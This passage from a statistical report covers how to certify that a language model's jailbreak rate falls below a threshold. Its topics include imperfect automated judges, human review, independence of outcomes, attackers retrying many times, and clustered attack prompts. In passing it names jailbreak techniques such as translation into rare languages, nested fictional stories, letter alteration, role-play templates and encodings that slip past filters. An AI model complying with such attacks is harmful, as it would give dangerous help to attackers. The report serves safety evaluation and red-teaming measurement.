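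Missed harms, unlike false alarms, make the measured rate too low. If a judge raises no false alarms but catches only half of the harmful outputs, 2,995 prompts without a flag show only that the true rate is below 0.2%, not 0.1%. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. A judge that never flags anything would pass every model, yet it is right 99.9% of the time when 0.1% of outputs are harmful.

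False alarms and missed harms can partly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which they cancel exactly, which is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) in this report's notation. For the judge in the example, this is 4.8%. At lower true rates, the observed rate is too high, so a certificate based on it would be valid but almost impossible to get. If the evaluator removes the false alarms, the missed harms make the observed rate too low.

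### How much the choice of judge matters

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tests an attack that translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and succeeds if any of the four attempts works. The researchers used 50 requests on each of three models. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a mean success rate of 96.0%. A Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions gave 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

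However, a model judge does not always give the lower rate. For an attack based on nested science-fiction stories, a fine-tuned classifier counted no successes in 150 cases and the Qwen3 judge counted 56. The study has no human labels for each response, so the TPR and FPR of these judges cannot be calculated. By the study's calculation, if one judged success in 50 attempts is enough to count a request as successful, a judge with an FPR of 1% and independent errors would wrongly count 39.5% of requests for which all 50 responses were harmless.

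Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the measured harmful rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses to 400 HarmBench requests using 12 prompts that all defined harm in the same way. The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that spread came from wording rather than method. Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive category, while the judge found no harassment under any prompt.

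The result for MiniMax M2, the safest model in the study, is more worrying for certification. Its rate ranged from 0.0% to 4.2%. If the outcomes were independent, the lowest result would be enough to certify a rate below 1%, but the highest would be far too high. Zhang had no human labels either, so the study can't show which judge prompt is right. An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the lowest rate has the same problem as one who tries several bounds.

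In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 attack outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and found that 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) On a balanced subset of these outputs, four other judges were often close to random guessing. This overstates how poorly they do on ordinary outputs, because the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every output in the subset. Because people labeled only flagged outputs, their labels show how many flags were false but not how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

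### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

An evaluator can deal with false alarms by having people check them, and with missed harms by measuring how often they happen. Before the run, the evaluator fixes the judge, its prompt and the number of attack prompts, n, and divides the error probability δ into two parts, δ₁ and δ₂. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Run the n prompts and let the judge label every output.
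2. Have people review every flagged output and count the k that are really harmful.
3. Compute the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound U for k failures in n prompts, with error probability δ₁.
4. Run the judge on a separate sample of outputs that people have found to be harmful, and compute an exact lower bound B on its TPR, with error probability δ₂.
5. Certify the model if U/B is below the threshold τ.

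The review removes the FPR from the calculation. The probability that an output is harmful and the judge flags it is TPR·p, so U is an upper bound on TPR·p, and U/B is an upper bound on p. The probability that at least one of the bounds U and B fails is no more than δ₁ + δ₂ = δ.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and the evaluator runs 10,000 prompts with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.025. The judge flags 52 outputs, and the reviewers find that 2 of them are harmful. U is then 0.072%. To certify the model, the evaluator needs a lower bound on the TPR of at least 72.3%. The table shows what happens if the judge catches 90% of the known-harmful outputs.

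| Known-harmful outputs | Flagged | Lower bound on the TPR | Upper bound on the jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68.3% | 0.106% |
| 30 | 27 | 73.5% | 0.098% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% | 0.088% |
| 200 | 180 | 85.0% | 0.085% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% | 0.082% |

Thirty known-harmful outputs are just enough here, but planning on 30 would be risky, because a judge with a true TPR of 90% would catch at least 27 of them only about 65% of the time. With 100 outputs, the evaluator needs 82 catches, and the same judge would reach that more than 99% of the time. Using more than 200 would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the attack prompts. With a perfect judge and the whole 5% assigned to U, the bound would have been 0.063%.

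The evaluator can also divide δ unevenly between the prompts and the TPR. Suppose the judge flags 180 of 200 known-harmful outputs, and the reviewers confirm no harmful output in the run. For a threshold of 0.1%, the evaluator then needs about 4,340 prompts with an even split, or about 3,830 with 4% assigned to the prompts and 1% to the TPR. With a perfect judge, the evaluator would need 2,995.

If a model's jailbreak rate is 0.1%, people would have to read about 100,000 of its outputs to find 100 harmful ones. In practice the evaluator has to get harmful outputs elsewhere, such as from stronger attacks or from a version of the model without its safeguards, and assume that the judge catches the tested model's failures at least as often as it catches these. The judge can't help choose the sample, because a sample of outputs it had already flagged would give it a measured TPR of 100%.

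Showing that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are harmful requires reading a random sample of 2,995 of them and finding none harmful. This saves no reading, because a test without a judge requires the same number.

The reviewers can make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm a harmless output, the bound only rises, but if they dismiss a harmful one, the bound may be too low. The evaluator can allow for this by mixing the known-harmful outputs into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting only those that both the judge and the reviewers catch. B then applies to the judge and reviewers together.

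### Correcting the rate with a formula

Most recent work on noisy judges keeps the false alarms and subtracts them. Solving the formula for the observed rate for p gives

p = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With the numbers from the first example, it gives (0.5895% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate in that example.

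The evaluator has to estimate the FPR, and when harms are rare, a small error in that estimate can greatly change the corrected rate. The corrected rate is 0.21% if the estimate is 0.4% instead of 0.5%, and negative if the estimate is 0.6%. Reducing the typical error of the FPR estimate to 0.05 percentage points would take about 20,000 harmless outputs with human labels, compared with the 52 outputs that people labeled to review the flags.

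Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty from the labeled sample. In the variance used for this interval, the uncertainty about the TPR is multiplied by p² and the uncertainty about the FPR by (1 − p)², so when harmful outputs are rare, nearly all the outputs that people label should be harmless. The procedure above instead needs a labeled sample made up entirely of harmful outputs.

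In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) certify models by converting the threshold τ into a threshold for the observed rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR)·τ, then lowering that threshold to allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, this method often certified more good models than a small human-labeled sample alone when the judge was reliable.

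The method helps little when jailbreaks are rare. With the judge from the example and a threshold of 0.1%, the method's formula requires about 17,000 human-labeled harmless outputs to give even a model that is never jailbroken a 50% chance of passing, however many outputs the judge labels. People could certify that model without the judge by reading 2,995 outputs. More generally, the method's condition for the judge to be worth using requires a false positive rate below the jailbreak rate.

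The error guarantee is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample sizes, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures. They suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead, as the five-step procedure does.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate together with the judge's true and false positive rates, which they restrict to plausible ranges taken from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence. In return they accept some bias, which is reasonable for an estimate but not for a certificate.

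No formula can recover the true rate of harmful outputs from a judge that misses all of them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The observed defect rate was therefore zero, which the Rogan-Gladen correction can't turn into a useful estimate. The five-step procedure would at least prevent certification, because a check that catches 0 of 23 known defects has a lower bound of zero on its TPR.

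The cause was partly how the judge was connected to the rest of the pipeline. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's scores. An evaluator should therefore run the known-harmful outputs through the complete pipeline, not just show them to the judge.

### Mistakes that recur

A judge tends to repeat its errors on similar outputs. If it mistakes one translated request for a successful jailbreak, it will probably do so again. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

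Asking the same judge again does little to reduce errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled repeated verdicts from the same judge on which of two answers better followed an instruction. For Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, and a majority vote of five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Using different judges helps more, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

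If people review the outputs the judge flags, recurring false alarms only take up reviewers' time, but recurring misses are dangerous because the measured TPR depends on which kinds of harmful output are in the labeled sample. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful outputs in English and 20% of those in a rare language. If nine-tenths of the harmful outputs in the sample are in English, the measured TPR is 87.5%. If the model's safeguards work well in English, though, four-fifths of its real failures may be in the rare language. In that case the judge catches only 35% of all real failures, and the true jailbreak rate is 2.5 times what an evaluator would infer from the measured TPR.

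A TPR measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B mark answers to biology questions. The difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

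The evaluator can guard against an unrepresentative sample by measuring the TPR separately for each language or attack technique and using the lowest of the lower bounds as B. The evaluator doesn't need to divide δ further, because the certificate is valid as long as the bound holds for the group where the judge's true TPR is lowest. But each group needs its own known-harmful outputs, and a single group with a TPR of 20% would make the final bound at least five times as high as U. For such a group, it may be cheaper to have people read every output.

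## What must be independent: fixed prompt sets, random samples and repeated attempts

Even with a perfect judge, every bound so far requires independent outcomes. The evaluator's claim may be about the prompts in the test or about the wider set of attacks they were drawn from, and this determines what must be random for the outcomes to be independent.

### Where the proofs use independence

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's proofs use independence at the same step, to replace the mean of a product with the product of the means. The product has one factor, exp(sD), for each outcome, where D = p − X is the shortfall. Bernstein's inequality therefore needs independence as much as Hoeffding's does, even though it requires fewer prompts.

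Suppose an evaluator draws prompts at random and sends each one 30 times to a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. The 30 shortfalls for one prompt add up to 30D, and the logarithm of the mean of exp(30sD) is K(30s). The proofs use 30K(s) instead, because they assume the attempts are independent. For small s, K(s) is close to σ²s²/2, so K(30s) is about 900K(s), which is 30 times the value used in the proofs.

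At a threshold of 0.1%, Bernstein's formula requires 7,983 outcomes. An evaluator who sends 267 prompts 30 times each collects 8,010. But if the responses to each prompt are identical, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no failures 77% of the time (0.999^267). Sending each prompt 5,610 times would yield the 1.5 million outcomes that Hoeffding's bound requires, and the error probability would still be 77%.

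This can happen by accident. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that in part of their experiment, the 100 attempts per request were one attempt repeated. The prompt never changed, and the model ran with a fixed random seed at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. After they raised the temperature to 1, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main tests.

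The proofs allow outcomes to have different rates. They also allow some dependence, because the bounds hold whenever the mean of the product is at most the product of the means.

### Claims about a fixed set of prompts

Let q be a prompt's own rate, the chance that a fresh response to it is harmful. The fixed-set average is the mean of q over the prompts in a benchmark. If the evaluator makes a claim only about this average, the prompts are fixed and only the model's responses are random. Fresh responses to separate requests are independent unless, for example, the provider caches answers or changes the model during the run.

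It then doesn't matter who chose the prompts or how similar they are, so this kind of claim can be made about a curated attack set. Two nearly identical prompts may have nearly identical jailbreak rates, but the random choices that produce one response give no information about those that produce the other.

The jailbreak rate q usually differs from prompt to prompt, so the proofs multiply unequal factors. Hoeffding's limit of s²/8 holds for each factor. Bernstein's bound uses the average of q(1 − q) across the prompts, which equals p(1 − p) minus the variance of q, where p is the average rate. This average cannot exceed p(1 − p), so the sample sizes based on τ(1 − τ) remain valid.

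The exact plan for a clean run also remains valid. The chance of no harmful output is the product of the factors 1 − q, and a product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. This chance is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, so 299 responses are still enough for a threshold of 1%, provided that every prompt gets the same number of responses. For plans that allow failures, the binomial calculation still holds if they allow at most nτ − 1, by a theorem Hoeffding published in 1956. All such plans above meet this condition.

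Maurer and Pontil prove that their empirical Bernstein bound also holds when independent outcomes have different rates. The sample variance then includes both the randomness of the responses and the spread of the rates, but only the randomness causes error in the fixed-set average. The sample variance therefore overestimates, on average, the variance that causes error, which makes the bound wider but still valid.

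Repeating prompts can make a small benchmark large enough to certify a low average jailbreak rate. Six responses to each of the 520 AdvBench prompts give 3,120 responses, more than the 2,995 needed for a threshold of 0.1%. If none is harmful, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the average rate over those prompts is below 0.1%.

If the model always gave the same response to the same prompt, one pass through the benchmark would give the fixed-set average exactly. Setting the temperature to 0 does not quite guarantee identical responses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models at temperature 0 with five random seeds, and the judge's label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the judge.

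### Claims about an attack distribution

An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about attacks outside the benchmark needs to draw prompts independently at random from a stated attack distribution. If each prompt then gets one response, the outcomes are independent and each has the same probability p of being a jailbreak, so all the sample sizes given above apply.

In Ye (2026), *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, the average over the benchmark is called the fixed-benchmark target and the average over the source of its questions the super-population target. The variance between prompts separates them:

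p(1 − p) = mean of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The first term on the right comes from randomness in the responses. The second comes from which prompts the evaluator happened to draw. It matters for the attack distribution but not for the fixed set, since anyone repeating the test on a fixed set would use the same prompts.

Ye describes an extreme case in which half the questions always succeed and half always fail. The observed rate is then 50% in every run, so the fixed-set average has no sampling error. A bound designed for random questions would still use a variance of 0.25. Ye proves that several such bounds remain valid for a fixed set, but they are wider than necessary.

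An interval gets wider when it estimates a rate for the source of the questions instead of for the fixed set alone. In simulations with 1,000 questions and 128 responses to each, Ye estimated a smoothed version of the share of questions that a model can ever answer correctly. The median interval was 6.0 percentage points wide for the fixed set and 15.1 points wide after Ye added a margin for the draw of the questions.

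Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems and computed the usual interval as if the 495 results for each model were independent. This interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems tested.

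With n prompts and R responses to each, the variance of the observed rate as an estimate for the attack distribution is

(variance of q + mean of q(1 − q)/R)/n.

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term. On the programming benchmark, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so that term was small. Even unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues measured this at a temperature of 0.3 and leave open whether it holds at higher temperatures.

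If only responses cost money, sampling one response per prompt gives the most precise estimate for an attack distribution. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, the paper's formula for the best number of responses per prompt is √(c × mean of q(1 − q)/variance of q). On the paper's benchmark, sampling more than one response per problem became worthwhile when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a response.

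### Drawing from a finite pool without replacement

Evaluators often draw a random subset of a large pool and never use the same prompt twice. The outcomes are then dependent, because each harmless outcome slightly raises the share of harmful ones among the remaining prompts. This makes a long run of harmless outcomes less likely than it would be with independent draws, so it works in the evaluator's favor.

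Hoeffding showed in his 1963 paper that, for any continuous convex function, the mean of the function of a sum is no larger when the sample is drawn without replacement than when it is drawn with replacement. The exponential is convex, so the mean of exp(s × sum) is at most the product of the means of exp(s × each term), which the proofs use. Both Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities therefore remain valid, as *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015) explains.

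Robert Serfling tightened Hoeffding's inequality for this case in 1974. For a pool of M prompts, n in the exponent becomes n/(1 − (n − 1)/M), so the margin shrinks as the sample approaches the whole pool. Bardenet and Maillard slightly improved this result for samples of more than half the pool and derived similar versions of Bernstein's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound.

Suppose an evaluator has stored one response to each of the 520 AdvBench prompts and pays reviewers to judge a random sample of them. If they read 52 responses and find none harmful, correcting for sampling without replacement lowers Hoeffding's upper bound by only about a twentieth. If they read 400 and find none harmful, the correction lowers the bound from 6.1% to 2.9%.

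An exact calculation further reduces the number of responses to read. A rate of at least 1% would mean at least 6 harmful responses among the 520. A random sample of 204 has a 4.9% chance of missing all 6, so 204 sampled responses are enough to certify a rate below 1% if all are harmless, compared with 299 for independent draws. The certificate covers only the 520 stored responses, not new responses to the same prompts or responses to other prompts.

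### Thirty responses to each of 100 prompts

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from an attack distribution, samples 30 responses to each, and finds no harmful output. From these 3,000 responses, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the average rate of harmful responses over these 100 prompts is below 0.1%.

The responses show much less about the attack distribution. Suppose 1% of its prompts always succeed and the others never do. The chance that none of the 100 sampled prompts succeeds is 0.99^100, or 37%, whether each prompt gets one response or 30. With 3,000 different prompts, the chance of a clean run would be almost zero. The table gives the chance of a clean run for three attack distributions with the same true rate of 1%.

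| How the rates vary across prompts | 3,000 prompts, one response each | 100 prompts, 30 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 1% of the time | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 2% of prompts succeed half the time, the rest never | <0.1% | 13% |
| 1% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | <0.1% | 37% |

The last row is the worst case. For a given true rate p, a run with no harmful responses is most likely when each prompt either always succeeds or never does, and its probability is then (1 − p)^100. Without an assumption about how success rates vary between prompts, the upper confidence bound for the attack distribution is therefore 3.0%, the same as for one response to each of the 100 prompts. An evaluator can get a valid bound by treating the share of each prompt's responses that are harmful as one outcome, so that n is 100. The 3.0% bound does not apply to the attack distribution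 if somebody picked the 100 prompts instead of drawing them at random.

Real models fall between these extremes. Larsen sent 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to each of the four models 20 times, using four temperatures. The judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

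One response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average jailbreak rate over random prompts, because a prompt that succeeds 10% of the time contributes a harmful outcome 10% of the time. Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is not enough for a safety evaluation, which is true if the aim is to label individual prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response gave the same label as the full set of responses 92.5% of the time.

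Repeated responses to the same prompt can make a result hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that, for 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

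If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22% per response. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses were affected for one of the four. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive responses rather than prompts. But the share of prompts is more relevant for an attacker who can try five times.

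### Attackers who try more than once

A certificate based on one response per prompt bounds the success rate of an attacker who tries once. An attacker who sends the same request N times needs only one success. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Averaging this chance over the prompts gives the N-attempt rate.

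The one-attempt rate alone doesn't determine this average. All four attack distributions in the next table have a one-attempt rate of 0.1%.

| How the rates vary across prompts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 99.9 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 21% |
| 1% of prompts succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
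| 0.1% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Equal rates (the top row) are the worst case here, although they were the best case for an evaluator who repeats prompts. When a few prompts account for all the failures, retrying gains an attacker little, but an evaluator with few prompts can easily miss them. The evaluator will notice failures sooner if every prompt fails occasionally, but then a persistent attacker will eventually succeed with almost any prompt.

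The N-attempt rate is never higher than in the top row, so a one-attempt certificate also limits the N-attempt rate. If U is an upper confidence bound on the one-attempt rate, then 1 − (1 − U)^N is an upper confidence bound on the N-attempt rate. A certificate that the one-attempt rate is at most 0.1% therefore implies a rate of at most 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that fewer than 1% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts. Using this inequality, the evaluator would need 29,808 prompts with one response each and none of them succeeding. The evaluator could instead draw 299 prompts and make 100 attempts on each, counting a prompt as successful if any attempt succeeds. That takes 29,900 responses, almost the same number.

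The direct test is better for models whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts. If 0.1% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the model easily meets the 1% target. It would pass the direct test 74% of the time but would almost never pass the test with 29,808 prompts. The direct test also requires only 299 independent prompts, but it gives the judge 100 chances to raise a false alarm on each one.

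*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* illustrates that last problem. When the researchers repeated unaltered requests, a check for refusal phrases counted every request as a success. A Qwen3 judge counted 50% of them, and an informal manual review counted 42%. The study does not determine how many of the additional successes come from occasional failures of the model's safeguards and how many from incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counts.

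### Forecasting the rate over many attempts

Testing 1,000 attempts per prompt is expensive, so some researchers forecast the rate from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER. It assumes that the prompts' rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the N-attempt rate is then approximately

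1 − C × N^(−α),

where the constant C depends on α and β. A small α means that many prompts have rates close to zero, so the N-attempt rate rises slowly.

The usual version of SABER estimates α from n attempts per prompt. It then forecasts the share of prompts that will withstand all N attempts by multiplying the observed share that withstood n by (n/N)^α. For example, if 40% of prompts withstand 100 attempts and α is 0.2, about 25% should withstand 1,000.

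The researchers tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It tends to forecast too low a rate because it gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of ever succeeding.

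They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters at first succeeded less often than one that uses a trained model to write suffixes, but it had overtaken the suffix attack by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, according to the HarmBench classifier, the letter-altering attack had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the suffix attack on 75.2%. An evaluator who chose between them by their one-attempt rates would have picked the attack that succeeds on fewer requests when an attacker keeps trying.

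The Beta distribution does not always fit. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to an attack on a model with a self-check defense, making 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, a two-peaked pattern that a single Beta distribution could not reproduce. Their fit gave a rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but they measured 67.0%, so they drew no conclusions about more than 100 attempts. They used a different fitting method from SABER's and added a group of requests that never succeed, so this is evidence against the Beta assumption for that attack rather than a direct test of SABER.

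Without such an assumption, the data provide little information about much larger numbers of attempts. Ye points out that a prompt with no observed success may still have a small positive success rate, so the upper bound on the share of prompts that would eventually succeed stays close to 100%. Methods like SABER get their narrow intervals from the assumed shape of the distribution. If a run produces no successful jailbreaks, SABER's fitting procedure gives no usable estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as α approaches zero. The evaluator can then only use the inequality above or test the larger number of attempts directly.

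## Counting clusters of related prompts instead of prompts

Thirty responses to one prompt give an evaluator less information about an attack distribution than one response to each of thirty prompts. Thirty prompts built from one template also give less information than thirty unrelated prompts, though the loss is smaller. A cluster is a group of prompts whose outcomes tend to agree because they share a template, a request or a technique. Clusters do not matter for the fixed-set average, but an evaluator who wants to certify a model against new attacks has to account for them.

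### How attack sets come to contain clusters

People usually build large sets of attack prompts by combining a much smaller number of ingredients. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) puts harmful requests into shared wrappers drawn from 257 templates and four encodings. The 10,709 culture-specific prompts in *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, derive from only 1,452 underlying harms, and the prompts for one harm are paraphrases of each other. Automated attackers produce clusters too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues had a language model write 100 attacks for each of 45 sets of instructions, which they had derived from five templates.

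Lists of plain requests also contain near-duplicates. A survey of red teaming, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), reports that many items in AdvBench just rephrase "How to make a bomb". *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to another request in the set, with a similarity of 0.95 or more. Some researchers therefore use only a small part of it. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), like several earlier papers, uses 50 of the 520 requests.

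Prompts in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together because they test the same weakness. If a developer has trained a model to recognize a certain role-play template, the template will probably fail with nearly every request. Otherwise, it may work with many of them. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives indirect evidence of this. Without jailbreaks, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. With jailbreaks, it ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66% across topics. Role-play templates and structured wrappers worked better than other techniques. So the topic seems to matter less once a jailbreak is applied, and an evaluator who groups prompts only by topic could miss the more important clusters.

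Suppose an evaluator draws 30 templates at random, combines each with ten requests and gets 300 harmless responses. If the outcomes were independent, this would certify a jailbreak rate below 1%. But if 1% of templates always succeed and the rest never do, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.99^30, or 74%.

### Measuring clusters by text similarity

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for clusters in the text of the prompts. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then took a sample of the prompts and an equal number of random points spread evenly over the same space, and measured the distance from each to the nearest other prompt. The Hopkins statistic is the random points' share of the total distance. It is about 0.5 if the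 prompts are scattered at random and approaches 1 if they form tight groups.

| Attack set | Prompts | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Garak, latent injection | 64 | 0.880 |
| Garak, repeat | 36 | 0.814 |
| Garak, ANSI escape | 58 | 0.756 |
| Garak, JavaScript | 64 | 0.726 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 100 | 0.662 |
| HarmBench, standard | 200 | 0.632 |
| HarmBench, copyright | 100 | 0.609 |

Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, has prompts that are more clustered than HarmBench's. HarmBench's prompts score lower than the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which score 0.707.

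To estimate the number of clusters, Llewellyn and colleagues sent each prompt in the four Garak sets 25 times to two models. They then used a statistical model to group the prompts by embedding into different numbers of clusters, and favored the groupings that best explained the outcomes, assuming that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, an evaluator would need about 1,675 prompts to collect 299 clusters.

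These factors may not hold for other tests. Both models had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the attacks succeeded between about 4% and 70% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures. The method's intervals are also unsuitable for a certificate. Correcting for dependence normally widens an interval, but for one Garak set the naive 95% interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one only from 24% to 28%. The corrected interval is narrow because it covers the average over the clusters already in the set and doesn't account for which clusters happened to be included.

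Text similarity is also an imperfect guide to which outcomes agree. Two encoded requests may have hardly a character in common and still succeed for the same reason, namely that the encoding gets past the filter. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) compared ways of sorting benchmark questions into their known subjects. Grouping by the models' predictions worked best, embeddings came close, and measures based on shared words failed. (Subjects are easier to define than weaknesses in a safeguard, so this is probably the favorable case for embeddings.)

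The number of clusters also depends on the evaluator's similarity cut-off. Golchin and Wetter found that about 11% of AdvBench is unique at a cut-off of 0.85, but nearly 89% at 0.99. By their measure, HarmBench has more near-duplicates than a GSM8K sample of the same size, but the Hopkins statistic gives the opposite order for the full sets.

### The design effect

Suppose the prompts come in clusters of m, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in a cluster have correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation. The variance of a cluster's total number of failures is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

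mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If separate clusters are independent, their variances add up. The variance of the observed rate over n prompts is therefore

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n.

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an estimate with the same variance. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of ten, and Kaur points out that it is 3.4 for clusters of 25. Adding prompts to a cluster soon helps very little, because one cluster can never count for more than 1/ρ independent prompts, which is two prompts when ρ = 0.5.

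If each cluster has its own jailbreak rate and outcomes within it are otherwise independent, ρ is the variance of those rates divided by p(1 − p). Suppose the average rate p is 1% and only some templates ever succeed. If a tenth of the templates each succeed with a tenth of the requests, ρ is 0.09. If 2% of the templates each succeed half the time, ρ is 0.49, and if 1% always succeed, ρ is 1.

Measured correlations can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with questions generated from rules, about 45 per rule. For 30 models, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the design effect was about 40 and the benchmark was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), which asks the same questions on behalf of users with different disabilities, found a correlation of 0.45 between answers to the same question. In *Quantifying and Correcting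 Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated verdicts by a model on one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts. None of these tests counted rare jailbreaks, but they give little reason to assume that ρ is small.

### Bernstein's inequality with clusters as the units

An evaluator can apply Bernstein's inequality to clusters, because separate clusters are independent even if the prompts inside them are not. The outcome of a cluster is the share of its prompts that produce a harmful output. It lies between 0 and 1, has mean p, and has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. Putting this variance into Bernstein's formula gives the number of clusters, and multiplying by m gives the number of prompts:

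n ≥ L(2p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) + 2mt/3)/t².

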